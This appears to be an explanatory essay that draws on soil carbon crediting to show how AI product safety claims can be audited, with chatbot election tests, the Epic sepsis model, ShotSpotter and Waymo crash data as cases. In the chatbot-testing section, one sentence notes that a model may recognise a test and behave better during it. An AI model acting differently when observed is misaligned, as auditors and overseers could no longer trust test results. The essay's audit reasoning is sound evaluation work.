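Statisticians have a shortcut for this, called the rule of three. If each of $n$ independent trials has a probability $p$ of causing harm, the chance of seeing no harm at all is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives:

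$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With no events in $n$ trials, an auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about $3/n$. A weapons scanner that catches all 60 guns in a test could still miss up to 5% of them. A chatbot that gives no dangerous advice in 10,000 test conversations could still give it in up to 3 of every 10,000, or 3,000 times a day if it has 10 million daily conversations.

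*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, US road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles (3 divided by the human rate) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years.

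Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. Waymo's driverless taxis have since driven far more, so a company can collect that much evidence, but not before it puts its product on the road. Measurement also gets harder as cars get safer, because there are fewer crashes to count.

Measuring more common harms takes less driving. People cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, a self-driving car would have to drive about 4 million miles without an injury to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. But a car could cause fewer minor injuries and more deaths, so a company's injury data can't by itself show that its cars cause fewer deaths.

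An outcome claim is harder to prove than a low rate, because the auditor has to detect a difference between two rates. The soil formula still works if the sum of the two rates replaces $2s^2$. In an invented example, weapons injure 10 in every 100,000 students a year at schools with metal detectors, and a new scanner cuts this by a fifth. An auditor would need about 3.5 million students in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The 800 schools that had Evolv's scanners would supply only 800,000 students even if each had 1,000. If the scanner halved injuries, about 470,000 students per group would be enough. In practice the auditor would need more students than this, because one attack can injure several students, just as a developer learns less from several samples in one field than from the same number spread over many fields.

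A single school district therefore cannot realistically tell from its own injury records whether a scanner works. A chatbot company with hundreds of millions of users could detect quite small differences if it could find out what happened to users after they closed the app.

### A good score on the wrong measure

Serious harms are hard to count, so vendors usually report a proxy, something easier to measure that should rise and fall with the harm. This went badly with a hospital model sold by Epic Systems, a US company that supplies software for patient records. The model warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a reaction to infection that can quickly become fatal. Epic reported accuracy scores between 0.76 and 0.83. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so a coin toss would score 0.5.

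Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert setting they studied, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. The figure closest to a safety benefit is the 7% of sepsis patients whom the model flagged and doctors had not given antibiotics in time. Even those alerts would have helped only if staff had noticed them, believed them and acted.

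Epic disputed the findings, but in October 2022 the health news outlet STAT reported that the company had overhauled the model. Epic changed its definition of when sepsis begins, made the model rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

The antibiotics mattered because a doctor who orders them already suspects an infection. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found that Epic's model scored 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. The score fell to 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they counted only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. The model did well mostly when staff already suspected sepsis. A hospital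 that bought it because of the overall score would have had little evidence of how many patients it would save.

### The system tested and the system people use

An auditor can also apply a sensible measure to the wrong system. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on questions about how to vote. McQue (2026) reported for NPR, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, that 14% of October's answers were wrong or outdated, including one in three of those from Anthropic's Claude and one in ten from ChatGPT.

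Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. Programmers use this interface to connect their own software to the model, so it lacks some of the app's built-in features. The non-profit said it got comparable results on the web version, which suggests that the missing safeguards explain little of Claude's error rate. Anthropic's objection would still be a good one in many other tests. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a partnership to display voting information from the group Democracy Works when ChatGPT users ask about polling places or registration. A tester using the developer interface would probably never see that information.

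The objection can also excuse too much, since no audit would count against vendors if they could dismiss every bad result by pointing to a safeguard that was missing or came later. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes an earlier test, before the 2024 elections, in which none of the answers collected from OpenAI's GPT-4 mentioned CanIVote.org, the site OpenAI had promised to direct voters to. Anthropic announced a pop-up linking Claude's users to voting information only after that test.

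Verra's rules for digital soil mapping offer a workable answer. Project developers may train their soil model on almost any data, but they must validate it with samples taken inside the project and in the right season. For a chatbot, an auditor would similarly test the app that the public uses, with its normal settings, and record the version and date. Tests through the developer interface are cheaper and can cover many more questions, so the auditor could run most of the test there and repeat a random part of it in the app. If the two sets of answers differ, the auditor should use the results from the app. Unlike soil, a model may recognise a test and behave better during it, and this check would not catch that.

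### Borrowing the soil methods

Pooling data across sites is the easiest soil carbon method to apply to AI audits. A single hospital or school can seldom measure a rare harm alone, but an auditor could combine records from hundreds of them, as Potash and colleagues would combine fields. The auditor would need detailed records from only some sites, chosen at random. Vendors tend to offer case studies from satisfied customers, which are biased in the same way as soil samples taken only from a developer's best fields.

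Remeasurement would mean returning after a fixed period to count the outcomes the claim was about. For the sepsis model, those would be deaths and late treatments. Hospitals could keep using the accuracy score in the meantime, the way soil developers use a model between rounds of sampling, as long as nobody treated the score as the final result.

Correcting a model's errors matters more as AI vendors rely more on automated graders, which are AI models that read conversations and count the harmful replies. Suppose a grader finds harm in 1% of an old chatbot's replies and 0.4% of a new one's, so the vendor reports a 60% reduction. Human reviewers then check a random sample and find that the grader missed a fifth of the old chatbot's harmful replies but half of the new one's, perhaps because the new ones are subtler. The true rates are 1.25% and 0.8%, and the reduction is 36%. If the grader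 had missed half of the harmful replies from each chatbot, the 60% figure would have been right. As in Verra's true-up, the auditor needs to know whether the errors differ between the two things being compared, which requires checking the grader on both chatbots.

Reviewers can make this correction because they can read what both chatbots wrote. No record exists of the conversations people would have had without a chatbot, so an auditor checking an outcome claim must find the baseline somewhere else.

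## How do soil schemes decide what would have happened anyway?

Soil schemes first assess whether the farmer would have adopted the practice without payment, which determines whether the project qualifies. They then estimate how much carbon the soil would have gained or lost without the project, which determines how many credits it earns. A project can qualify honestly and still earn far too many credits, as seems to have happened in Australia in 2023.

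### Did the farmer need the money?

*The Additionality Double Standard* (Salzman and Weisbach, 2024) describes a test that the American Carbon Registry uses. A project must go beyond what the law requires and beyond common practice in its industry and region, and it must face at least one financial, technological or institutional barrier. Verra and Gold Standard have similar tests.

The rule that credited practices must not already be required by law is easy to check but excludes very little, because the law allows people to do many things they would never do. The Massachusetts Audubon Society, a conservation charity, sold credits for not logging 9,700 acres that it was almost certainly going to protect anyway. California's regulator approved the credits because the society could legally have cut down the trees. Salzman and Weisbach add that the test discourages regulation, because if a state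 made cover crops compulsory, its farmers would stop qualifying for credits.

A common-practice cut-off can fail too, because even where few farmers in a region use a practice, many of those who sign up may have planned to use it anyway. Suppose 100 of a county's 1,000 farmers plan to plant cover crops next year. A carbon payment attracts all 100, because it pays them for what they already meant to do, and it persuades 50 of the other 900. Two-thirds of the farmers in the scheme would have planted cover crops without the payment, compared with 10% of all farmers in the county.

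Economists call this adverse selection. Macintosh, Butler and colleagues (2025) say in *Submission to the ERAC review* that it makes additionality at least as serious a problem as measurement in Australia's soil scheme. The market doesn't correct it, because farmers who would have changed their practices anyway can sell credits cheaply, and buyers like cheap credits.

To prove a financial barrier, the developer submits forecasts showing that the practice loses money without credits. The verifier judges whether the assumptions are defensible and whether a small change in them would reverse the result. If cover crops cost $40 an acre and the developer predicts that they will save $30 in fertiliser, the farmer would lose $10 an acre without credits, so the project passes. It would fail with a predicted saving of $45, and the developer would earn nothing, which gives the developer an incentive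 to predict a low saving.

### Why early adopters miss out

Many schemes also have a look-back period, which excludes farmers who used the practice in the years before they joined. A farmer who stopped ploughing in 2010 may have stored more carbon than a neighbour who stops this year, but a payment made now can't have caused that storage.

Excluding such farmers is sound accounting, but it is hard on those who acted first and gives others a reason to wait until a scheme opens. A farmer could even plough up a no-till field, releasing carbon, then wait out the look-back period and return to no-till. Most of the protocols in CarbonPlan's review were less strict, which helps early adopters but allows credits for gains that the credits did not cause.

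A farmer can also satisfy a rule about new practices without changing much. Australia's Clean Energy Regulator requires at least one new land management activity. Macintosh and colleagues describe a farmer who improves the fertiliser regime, registers a project several years later and names planting legumes as the new activity. The project can then earn credits for any later rise in soil carbon, including any part caused by the improved fertiliser regime.

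Government conservation programmes have paid for these practices for much longer than carbon markets have, so they provide some evidence of how many farmers would have acted unpaid. In a 2013 *Land Economics* paper, Mezzatesta, Newburn and Woodward compared Ohio farmers who received such payments with similar farmers who did not. They estimated that about nine-tenths of the cover cropping in the programmes was additional, but only about a fifth of the conservation tillage, a category that includes no-till. The gap makes sense because ploughing less saves fuel and labour, while cover crops need new seed every year.

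If carbon payments attracted farmers in the same way, a scheme would issue about five no-till credits for every real one. The true figure could differ a lot, because carbon contracts differ from government grants and the researchers could adjust only for differences between farmers that their survey recorded. But a gap this large is a good reason not to judge both practices by the same regional cut-off.

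### From farmers to tonnes

Once a project qualifies, the developer needs a baseline. The simplest is the amount of carbon in the soil on the day the project starts. This assumes that nothing would have changed without the project, so the project gets credit for all the carbon the soil gains afterwards, including gains caused by the weather. Suppose a run of wet years adds 2 tonnes of carbon per hectare to every field in a district, and a new grazing practice adds another 0.3. The project earns 8.4 credits per hectare before deductions, although the practice accounts for only 1.1.

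A developer can estimate what would have happened anyway by using control plots, which are nearby fields that kept the old practice. If the soil in those fields gained 2 tonnes of carbon, the developer subtracts 2 tonnes from the project's gain. But the result depends on which fields the developer picks, and comparing against badly run ones makes the project look better. Assigning the new practice to fields at random would prevent this, though some farmers who want to adopt it would have to wait.

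A developer can also model the baseline, without using neighbouring farms for comparison. The developer feeds the farm's past practices and the actual weather into a soil simulation and subtracts the result from the project's gain. Rain then affects the baseline and the project equally, as long as the model represents its effect correctly. The developer also has to assume that the farmer would have kept the same practices, which becomes less plausible every year in a district where no-till is spreading.

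A standardised baseline compares every farm in a region with the same figure, often an average. It is cheap to use and hard for an individual farmer to manipulate. But suppose half the farms in a region would gain 0.2 tonnes per hectare a year without any payment and half would lose 0.2. The average is zero, so the gaining farms can earn credits without doing anything new. The losing farms, where a change would help most, would have to make up 0.2 tonnes per hectare a year before they earned anything.

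The European Union's 2024 regulation on carbon removals and carbon farming makes standardised baselines the default. A standardised baseline represents the normal performance of comparable practices in similar local conditions. The regulation allows a project-specific baseline only where the circumstances justify it. A project that uses the standardised baseline automatically counts as additional, so it does not have to prove that it needed the money. The drafters saw this as a way to recognise farmers who acted early, but as in the last example, some of those farmers will earn credits for carbon they would have stored anyway.

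The details are in separate methodologies for each type of activity. The European Commission adopted the ones for carbon farming in July 2026, according to Carbon Market Watch's *Faulty to the Core II* (2026). That gave the European Parliament and the member states' governments at least two months to object. The EU had already published the methodologies for permanent removals in its official journal in April, despite resistance from Parliament's environment committee. Carbon Market Watch, a campaign group, calls the carbon farming rules inadequate and thinks they got worse with every revision.

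### Credits for rain

Australia's current soil method, from 2021, uses the soil carbon stock at the start of a project as its baseline. The Australian Government's explanatory statement (2021) says that credited gains must be additional to business as usual. In practice, a project earns credits for the increase since its first soil samples, minus some discounts and any rise in the farm's own emissions, and it doesn't have to sample a comparison field.

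In 2023 the government issued about 250,000 credits under the method. They went to six projects, according to Rabobank's *Agribusiness Monthly* (2024). Mitchell, Takeda and colleagues (2024) found in *Making soil carbon credits work for climate change mitigation* that the credits implied soil carbon gains of roughly 2 to 8 tonnes per hectare a year, while Australian field studies report about 0.1 to 1.2. Rainfall over the measurement period was in the top tenth of the historical range. Mitchell and colleagues combined soil and plant measurements with satellite data on how green the land was, and concluded that the gains were "largely attributable to above-average rainfall rather than project interventions". They report that the gains did not last once rainfall returned to average.

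To guard against short-term swings, the scheme held back 25% of a project's credits after the first remeasurement, down from 50% in earlier versions of the method. That was too little for gains of this size. The government would have had to hold back 40% to bring 2 tonnes down to 1.2, the top of the range in field studies, and 85% to bring 8 tonnes down to the same level. Mitchell and colleagues recommend measuring for at least five years before issuing any credits, and checking reported gains against science-based limits on what farming can achieve.

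Donald, Crossley and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Mitchell et al. 2024*, took Mitchell et al. (2024) to claim that early credits reflected good weather "rather than improved land management". Mitchell, Takeda and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Donald et al., (2025)*, replied that they had never claimed this, and that they had found rainfall to be the main driver while acknowledging that management played a part. Their denial is a little too strong, because the abstract of their original paper comes close to making that claim. How much management contributed remains in dispute. Measurements from the paid farms alone can't easily settle this, because those farms got the new practices and the rain at the same time.

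*Temporal changes in soil carbon and nitrogen in response to grazing management*, published in *PLOS ONE*, compares land under different management. The ecologist David Lindenmayer and colleagues measured soil carbon at 50 farm sites in New South Wales in 2011 and again in 2022, after three unusually wet years. Some sites had no livestock, some had rotational grazing for up to 45 days a year, and some had continuous grazing. Carbon rose under all three regimes, and most under continuous grazing, as the researchers explain in *Are soil carbon schemes really working?*, published in Pearls and Irritations. These results suggest that a farmer who switched from continuous to rotational grazing could have earned credits under Australia's rules while storing less carbon than without the switch.

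The study covers one region and two dates. The researchers think rain probably caused the rise, but they could not test this by experiment. Lindenmayer and his co-author Andrew Macintosh are also not neutral, since the submission they both signed to the government's review argues for scrapping the method.

That submission cites a longer record from a site in Queensland where native trees grew undisturbed. Over 33 years, soil carbon there varied between 52 and 61 tonnes per hectare and rose by 5.8 tonnes overall, or about 0.18 tonnes a year, with no change in management. A 2010 review of Australian field studies found that improved grazing added 0.1 to 0.3 tonnes per hectare a year.

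Developers can also profit from these swings by choosing when to sample. They can choose intervals of one to five years and have little reason to report a loss. Macintosh and colleagues describe a hypothetical project that has no effect but takes its first samples in a poor year. It earns about 16 credits per hectare over 25 years, 14 of them in the first four years. Projects that start in a good year don't cancel this out, because nobody has to hand back credits when carbon falls.

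Landholders are more likely to earn credits by chance if they split their land into several projects. Queensland's environment department simulated the method in *Exploring the behaviour of the ACCU Scheme 2021 Soil Carbon Method* (DETSI, 2025) and found that sampling error gives a project with no change in carbon at least a 40% chance of earning credits. If a landholder registers ten such projects side by side, each with the minimum number of samples, the chance that at least one earns credits is above 99%. Macintosh and colleagues found many clusters of adjoining projects under a single developer and suspect gaming, though developers may have other reasons to divide land this way.

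### A cap on credits

The Emissions Reduction Assurance Committee, the statutory body that oversees Australia's crediting methods, finished reviewing the soil method in April 2026. The method met five of the six official integrity standards but failed the requirement that estimates be conservative. A method has to meet all six, and the review's official page, *Periodic Review of the Soil Organic Carbon method 2021* (2025), states that this one "does not comply" with the standards. AgriProve, the country's largest soil carbon developer, noted the five standards met and welcomed the result as a vote of confidence in *Review backs soil carbon* (2026).

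The committee recommended an immediate cap on credits equivalent to 3 tonnes of soil carbon (about 11 credits) per hectare a year after discounts, according to Australia's climate department, DCCEEW (2026). The committee also wanted better sampling, annual publication of the scheme's overall results and a limit on registering several projects on one landholding, according to Beef Central's *Soil carbon projects get green light as long-awaited review handed down* (2026).

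Argus Media's *Australia to cap soil carbon crediting due to integrity* (2026) reports that projects committing to store carbon for 100 years would get a higher annual limit of 3.8 tonnes, but only 7 of the 823 registered projects have done so. The cap would accumulate, so a 25-year project could earn credits for up to 75 tonnes per hectare in total. It could claim carbon above the annual limit later if the carbon was still in the soil.

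AgriProve expects the cap to have little effect on its projects. The Carbon Market Institute, the industry's main association, supports the cap in its *Consultation on Proposed Changes to the Soil Organic Carbon Method 2021 Supplement* (2026), but only as a temporary safeguard. It argues that some gains above 3 tonnes may be real, and asks the government to keep recording what projects measure and to leave alone the credits already issued. The consultation closed on 18 August 2026, and no final decision appears to have followed by early December.

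The cap would limit the worst errors but would not change the baseline. If a project measures a gain of 8 tonnes, of which farming caused 1.2, the cap cuts the credit to 3 tonnes, which is still 1.8 more than farming caused. If rain adds 2.5 tonnes and farming adds 0.3, the total is under the cap, so the project gets credit for all 2.8 tonnes, even though rain caused about nine-tenths of the gain.

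AgriProve's lack of concern is easy to understand. Farquhar, Addinsall and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Soil Carbon Projects* that the first 34 projects to receive credits averaged 6.0 credits per hectare a year, or about 1.6 tonnes of carbon. That is above the range Mitchell and colleagues give for field studies, but only about half the cap. Most of the paper's authors list AgriProve as an affiliation, and their average leaves out land that earned nothing. One project in their sample earned its credits on 550 of its 3,745 hectares.

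Making developers wait for the excess should help with rain, because a gain from a wet spell will often shrink in the next dry one. But carbon can also persist for reasons unrelated to the project, as it did under the trees in Queensland. The method measures the total change in soil carbon. A cap would be a good remedy if the method only overestimated the effect of farming, but separating that effect from rain requires a comparison with similar fields outside the project or a model that accounts for the weather. The committee found that the method met the additionality standard, so it did not need to recommend either.

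### Are offsets held to an unfair standard?

Salzman and Weisbach think critics demand more proof from offsets than from almost any other kind of support. Governments routinely pay people for what they would have done anyway. A US tax credit has helped finance about 3 million homes for low-income tenants, and developers would have built some of them without it. None of the six most expensive climate and energy provisions in the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act requires proof that the subsidized activity wouldn't have happened anyway. Salzman and Weisbach attribute the difference mainly to framing, because a company with a bad offset appears to have broken a promise, while a badly targeted subsidy just looks inefficient.

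One proposal is for offset schemes to borrow cheaper methods from subsidies. A scheme could limit payments to places where farming practices are worst, and accept that some farmers there would have changed anyway. It could also require buyers to retire more than one credit for each tonne they emit. On the Ohio figures, a buyer would need about five no-till credits per tonne but only 1.1 cover-crop credits. This requires measuring how many farmers would have changed without payment, but surveying a whole region for this is far cheaper than verifying every farm.

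The double standard is partly justified because an offset can do harm that a subsidy doesn't. Suppose a scheme pays for 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide storage, 40 of which would have happened anyway. If a government pays for the storage as a subsidy, the atmosphere ends up with 60 tonnes less carbon dioxide. If companies buy the 100 tonnes as offsets and emit 100 tonnes that they would otherwise have cut, the atmosphere ends up with 40 tonnes more. A housing tax credit that pays for a home someone would have built anyway wastes money, but it doesn't reduce the number of homes.

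Salzman and Weisbach's case is stronger when the buyer would never have cut its emissions. A bad credit then wastes the buyer's money and misleads its customers without adding to emissions. Even so, they don't think offset schemes can tolerate the problem as many subsidy programmes do, because almost any farm or forest could claim to be storing carbon and the false claims would swamp the market.

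Macintosh and colleagues doubt that anyone can design a sound soil carbon method, and want the Australian government to support soil health in other ways. A subsidy would also let the government pay early adopters, since nobody would use their carbon to justify emitting more.

The standard of proof for an AI safety claim could likewise depend on whether the customer uses the product alongside existing safeguards or in place of them. If a school adds a weapons scanner to its metal detectors and the scanner prevents nothing, the school has mostly wasted its money. If the school removes the metal detectors because the vendor said the scanner was better, a false claim can leave students less safe than before. A vendor that wants its product to replace another safeguard should therefore need stronger evidence of what would have happened without the product.

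## Would people have been as safe without the AI product?

An auditor has four main ways to estimate how much harm would have occurred without an AI product. From weakest to strongest, they are a before-and-after comparison, a matched comparison, a staggered rollout and a holdout group.

### Four ways to build a baseline

Comparing harm before and after a product arrives credits the product with the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime, just as farm practice got credit for the effects of the wet years in Australia. The method also tends to make products bought in a crisis look more effective than they are. If a school averages two stabbings a year, has five in a bad year and then buys a scanner, the number will probably fall the next year whether or not the scanner works.

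Raw counts can also make a product look worse than it is. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reported that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet of driverless taxis grew, although its crash rate per mile fell.

In a matched comparison, an auditor compares people or places that used the product with similar ones that went without it over the same period, so a national trend affects both groups. The remaining bias comes from differences between those who choose the product and those who don't. For example, a hospital that buys a sepsis model may also be hiring more nurses, and the auditor can adjust only for recorded differences.

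In a staggered rollout, sites get the product on different dates, and those still waiting serve as the baseline for those that already have it. The auditor compares how much each site changed, so permanent differences between sites cancel out. This works best if a lottery sets the order. If a city starts with its most violent districts, violence there may fall back towards normal after the product arrives, even if the product has no effect. The comparison ends once the last site has the product.

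A holdout group is chosen at random to go without the product, so it should be similar on average to the group that gets it, even in ways nobody measured. The remaining problems are mostly practical. People in the holdout group may get a similar product elsewhere, the product may affect them indirectly, and detecting a rare harm may require millions of users. Software vendors can set up a holdout group easily because they often release updates to some users before others. Until somebody has shown that a product prevents deaths, a vendor has only a weak argument that withholding it is wrong.

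### Gunshot detection and falling crime

Gunshot detection systems, of which ShotSpotter is the best known in the United States, use microphones on rooftops and lampposts and software to detect likely gunfire and alert the police. A city that installed ShotSpotter at the end of 2023 would probably have seen fewer murders a year later, because murders fell by about 15% nationally in 2024, according to the FBI. But Chicago switched ShotSpotter off in September 2024, and its homicides fell by more than a quarter in 2025. Someone who only compared each city's killings before and after the change would conclude that both installing ShotSpotter and removing it had saved lives.

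Studies of ShotSpotter with a comparison group have mostly found no effect on shootings. Doucette and colleagues (2021), in the *Journal of Urban Health*, followed 68 large metropolitan counties from 1999 to 2016 and found no significant effect on gun homicides. However, the microphones often cover only a few square miles, so a local improvement could disappear in the county total. Eric Piza and colleagues avoided this problem in Kansas City, Missouri, by comparing the covered area with a weighted mix of uncovered areas that had a similar history of gun violence. Police collected more ballistic evidence in the covered area, but shootings did not measurably fall. A Chicago study made use of the fact that police districts got the system at different times, and it also found no significant reduction in gun violence.

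Supporters of gunshot detection argue that its purpose is to get help to victims whom nobody has reported. That is a reasonable claim about outcomes, but a vendor can't support it with a falling murder rate. The vendor would need to count the wounded people who survived but would have died without the system.

### Waymo's claim

Waymo has the best-documented outcome claim of any AI product. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around five US cities. Waymo reports on its safety page that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places (about 182 instead of 1,023), and 95% fewer crashes causing a serious injury or death (about 3 instead of 58).

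In September, Waymo (2026) described the difference as "841 estimated injury-causing crashes prevented". As with the tonnes in a soil credit, nobody can identify the individual crashes.

Waymo also says, more vaguely, that its robotaxis are "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver", according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). That fits its figures for serious crashes, but on its figures for all injury crashes, the cars are between five and six times safer.

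Researchers can calculate a robotaxi company's crash rate this way only for Waymo. US regulators require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and according to Axios, only Waymo publishes the mileage data needed.

### How Waymo builds the human baseline

Waymo estimates how often human drivers crash from police crash records and traffic estimates for the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways, where it has driven few miles. It counts the vehicles in crashes rather than the crashes themselves, because an average crash involves 1.8 vehicles. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo counts every crash one of its cars is in, so the fair comparison is the human rate of one per 100 miles.

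Crash rates also differ between streets within a city, so Waymo weights the human rate by where its own cars drive. In an invented example, people have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown, so their average is 2.8. A robotaxi company that does four-fifths of its driving downtown would use a baseline of 5.2. If its cars had 2 crashes per million miles, the adjustment would raise its estimated crash reduction from 29% to 62%. The adjustment is right in principle, much as a soil developer should compare a sandy field with other sandy fields, but the estimate depends heavily on it.

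Waymo also adjusts for crashes that people don't report. Federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate by about 47%. Without that adjustment, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The estimate is national and may not fit these cities. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes in which an airbag went off, and the reduction in those is also 82%.

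The peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied much the same method to the first 56.7 million miles. Waymo publishes the crash list, the mileage and the geographic data, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by car insurers, checked Waymo's record in July 2026 by another method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, rather than estimating how many crashes people leave unreported. They dropped duplicates and about a quarter of the incidents, mostly ones that happened off public roads, weren't really crashes or occurred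 under manual driving. They judged that only 22% of the rest would or might have been reported.

That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a margin of error from 60% to 75%.

Judging which crashes a person would report is subjective, and Teoh and colleagues may have counted slightly too few. They call their method conservative because the police were involved in only 68% of the crashes they classed as reportable and 42% of the "maybes". But the police were also involved in 16% of the crashes they classed as not reportable, a much larger group. If those three percentages hold for Waymo's driverless cars, the police were involved in about 83 of the cars' crashes, not 64, and the reduction is closer to 60%. This is a rough check because police involvement doesn't always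 lead to a crash report, but the reduction is still large.

For injury crashes, the two analyses agree almost exactly overall and disagree about individual cities.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Human baseline, Waymo's analysis | Reduction | Human baseline, IIHS | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 71% | 1.33 | 81% |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 90% | 1.27 | 76% |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 65% | 1.73 | 77% |
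| All areas studied | 3.77 | 82% | 1.49 | 81% |

The human baseline for San Francisco is more than five times higher in Waymo's analysis than in IIHS's. Part of the gap comes from the adjustment for unreported injuries, and much of the rest probably comes from geography, since IIHS used the whole urban area while Waymo gave more weight to the places where its cars drive most. The two analyses also cover different periods. For crashes of all kinds, IIHS found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco, though Streetsblog's *Report: Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain this. A city official should believe that Waymo's cars cause far fewer injuries than human drivers, but shouldn't rely much on the exact percentage for one city.

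Insurance claims provide a third baseline, which doesn't depend on police reports. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, worked with Waymo to compare liability claims. In the first study, covering 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no injury claims. In the second, covering 25 million miles, it had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Against people driving recent models, the reductions were still 86% and 90%, so modern safety equipment explains little of the difference. The studies are not independent of Waymo, whose director of safety research co-wrote the first. Liability claims also leave out many crashes that other people caused.

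### Quiet streets, empty cars and remote staff

Zipper's *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Bloomberg, January 2026) collected the main objections. The Argument soon published a rebuttal, *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that he had seen no unbiased analysis and that Waymo controls what it releases. The IIHS study has since answered part of this complaint, but IIHS still had to rely on Waymo's mileage and on the companies' own accounts of their crashes.

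Operators' descriptions of crashes can mislead readers. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model classify crashes from these descriptions and checked the results against a separate record of where the vehicles made contact. The model agreed with the contact record in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the record indicated that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. Jang thinks the model was following the operators' framing.

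Liu also objects that Waymo's cars have mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less. The IIHS data support this concern. 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 or below, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Neither analysis fully corrects for this difference. But other differences bias the comparison against Waymo. About 41% of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, which suggests that its cars do a larger share of their driving at night, when crash rates are higher.

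Jang compares how often cars strike and are struck in rear-end crashes, which doesn't require mileage data. When one human driver runs into the back of another, there is one striking car and one struck car, so the ratio across all human drivers is 1. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another car about once for every eight times they were struck, a ratio of 0.12. Quiet streets alone should reduce both counts together, leaving the ratio unchanged. Sudden braking could produce the same low ratio by causing more people to hit the robotaxi, but Teoh and colleagues estimate that Waymo's cars are also struck from behind less often per mile than human drivers are.

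A better objection, made by Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, is that around half of Waymo's miles in California are driven with no passenger inside to hurt. Nearly half of the crashed Waymo cars in the IIHS study were empty. Jang found that 28% of the more serious driverless crashes caused an injury, compared with 66% of similar crashes involving human drivers. When the driverless car was occupied, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap.

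Empty cars affect how often a crash injures someone much more than how often cars crash. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone involved, including people outside the car, and that airbags go off even in empty cars. Its reductions in airbag-deployment crashes and in pedestrian injuries are at least as large as its overall reduction in injuries. Empty cars probably inflate the 82% figure somewhat, but they can't explain most of it.

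Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues that no safety claim is complete without information about the remote staff who help the cars. Waymo says an outside audit found that its remote assistance follows industry best practice. For a claim about outcomes, the remote staff are part of the product, and the crash record already reflects their work. But the record applies only to cars with a similar level of help, so it would be weaker evidence of Waymo's safety if the company halved its remote staff.

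### Deaths are still too rare to compare

Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, noted that Waymo had been involved in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, without being directly responsible for either. That is one fatal crash per 64 million miles, which looks worse than the US drivers' average of about 80 million miles per death.

The difference could easily be chance. At the human rate, 127 million miles of driving would result in 1.6 deaths on average, and in two or more about 47% of the time. The comparison is also uneven. When two human drivers collide and someone dies, the national figure counts one death against the miles of both cars. Raifman counts the whole death against Waymo's miles, even if the other driver caused the crash. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. Against that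 baseline, Waymo looks slightly better than people. Two events are too few to support either conclusion, and Koopman thinks a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles.

Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to make a claim about deaths alone, so it combines them with serious injuries. Zipper criticises this, but a vendor shouldn't publish a comparison it can't support. A buyer could still misread "95% fewer serious injury or worse crashes" as a finding about deaths.

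### Which human driver, and which trip?

The average human driver may be the wrong comparison because that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues say that beating it does not by itself make a driverless car "safe". Waymo has tested its software in simulations against a model of a sober driver who is watching the road. It can't make the same comparison with crash rates because nobody knows how many miles people drive sober and attentive.

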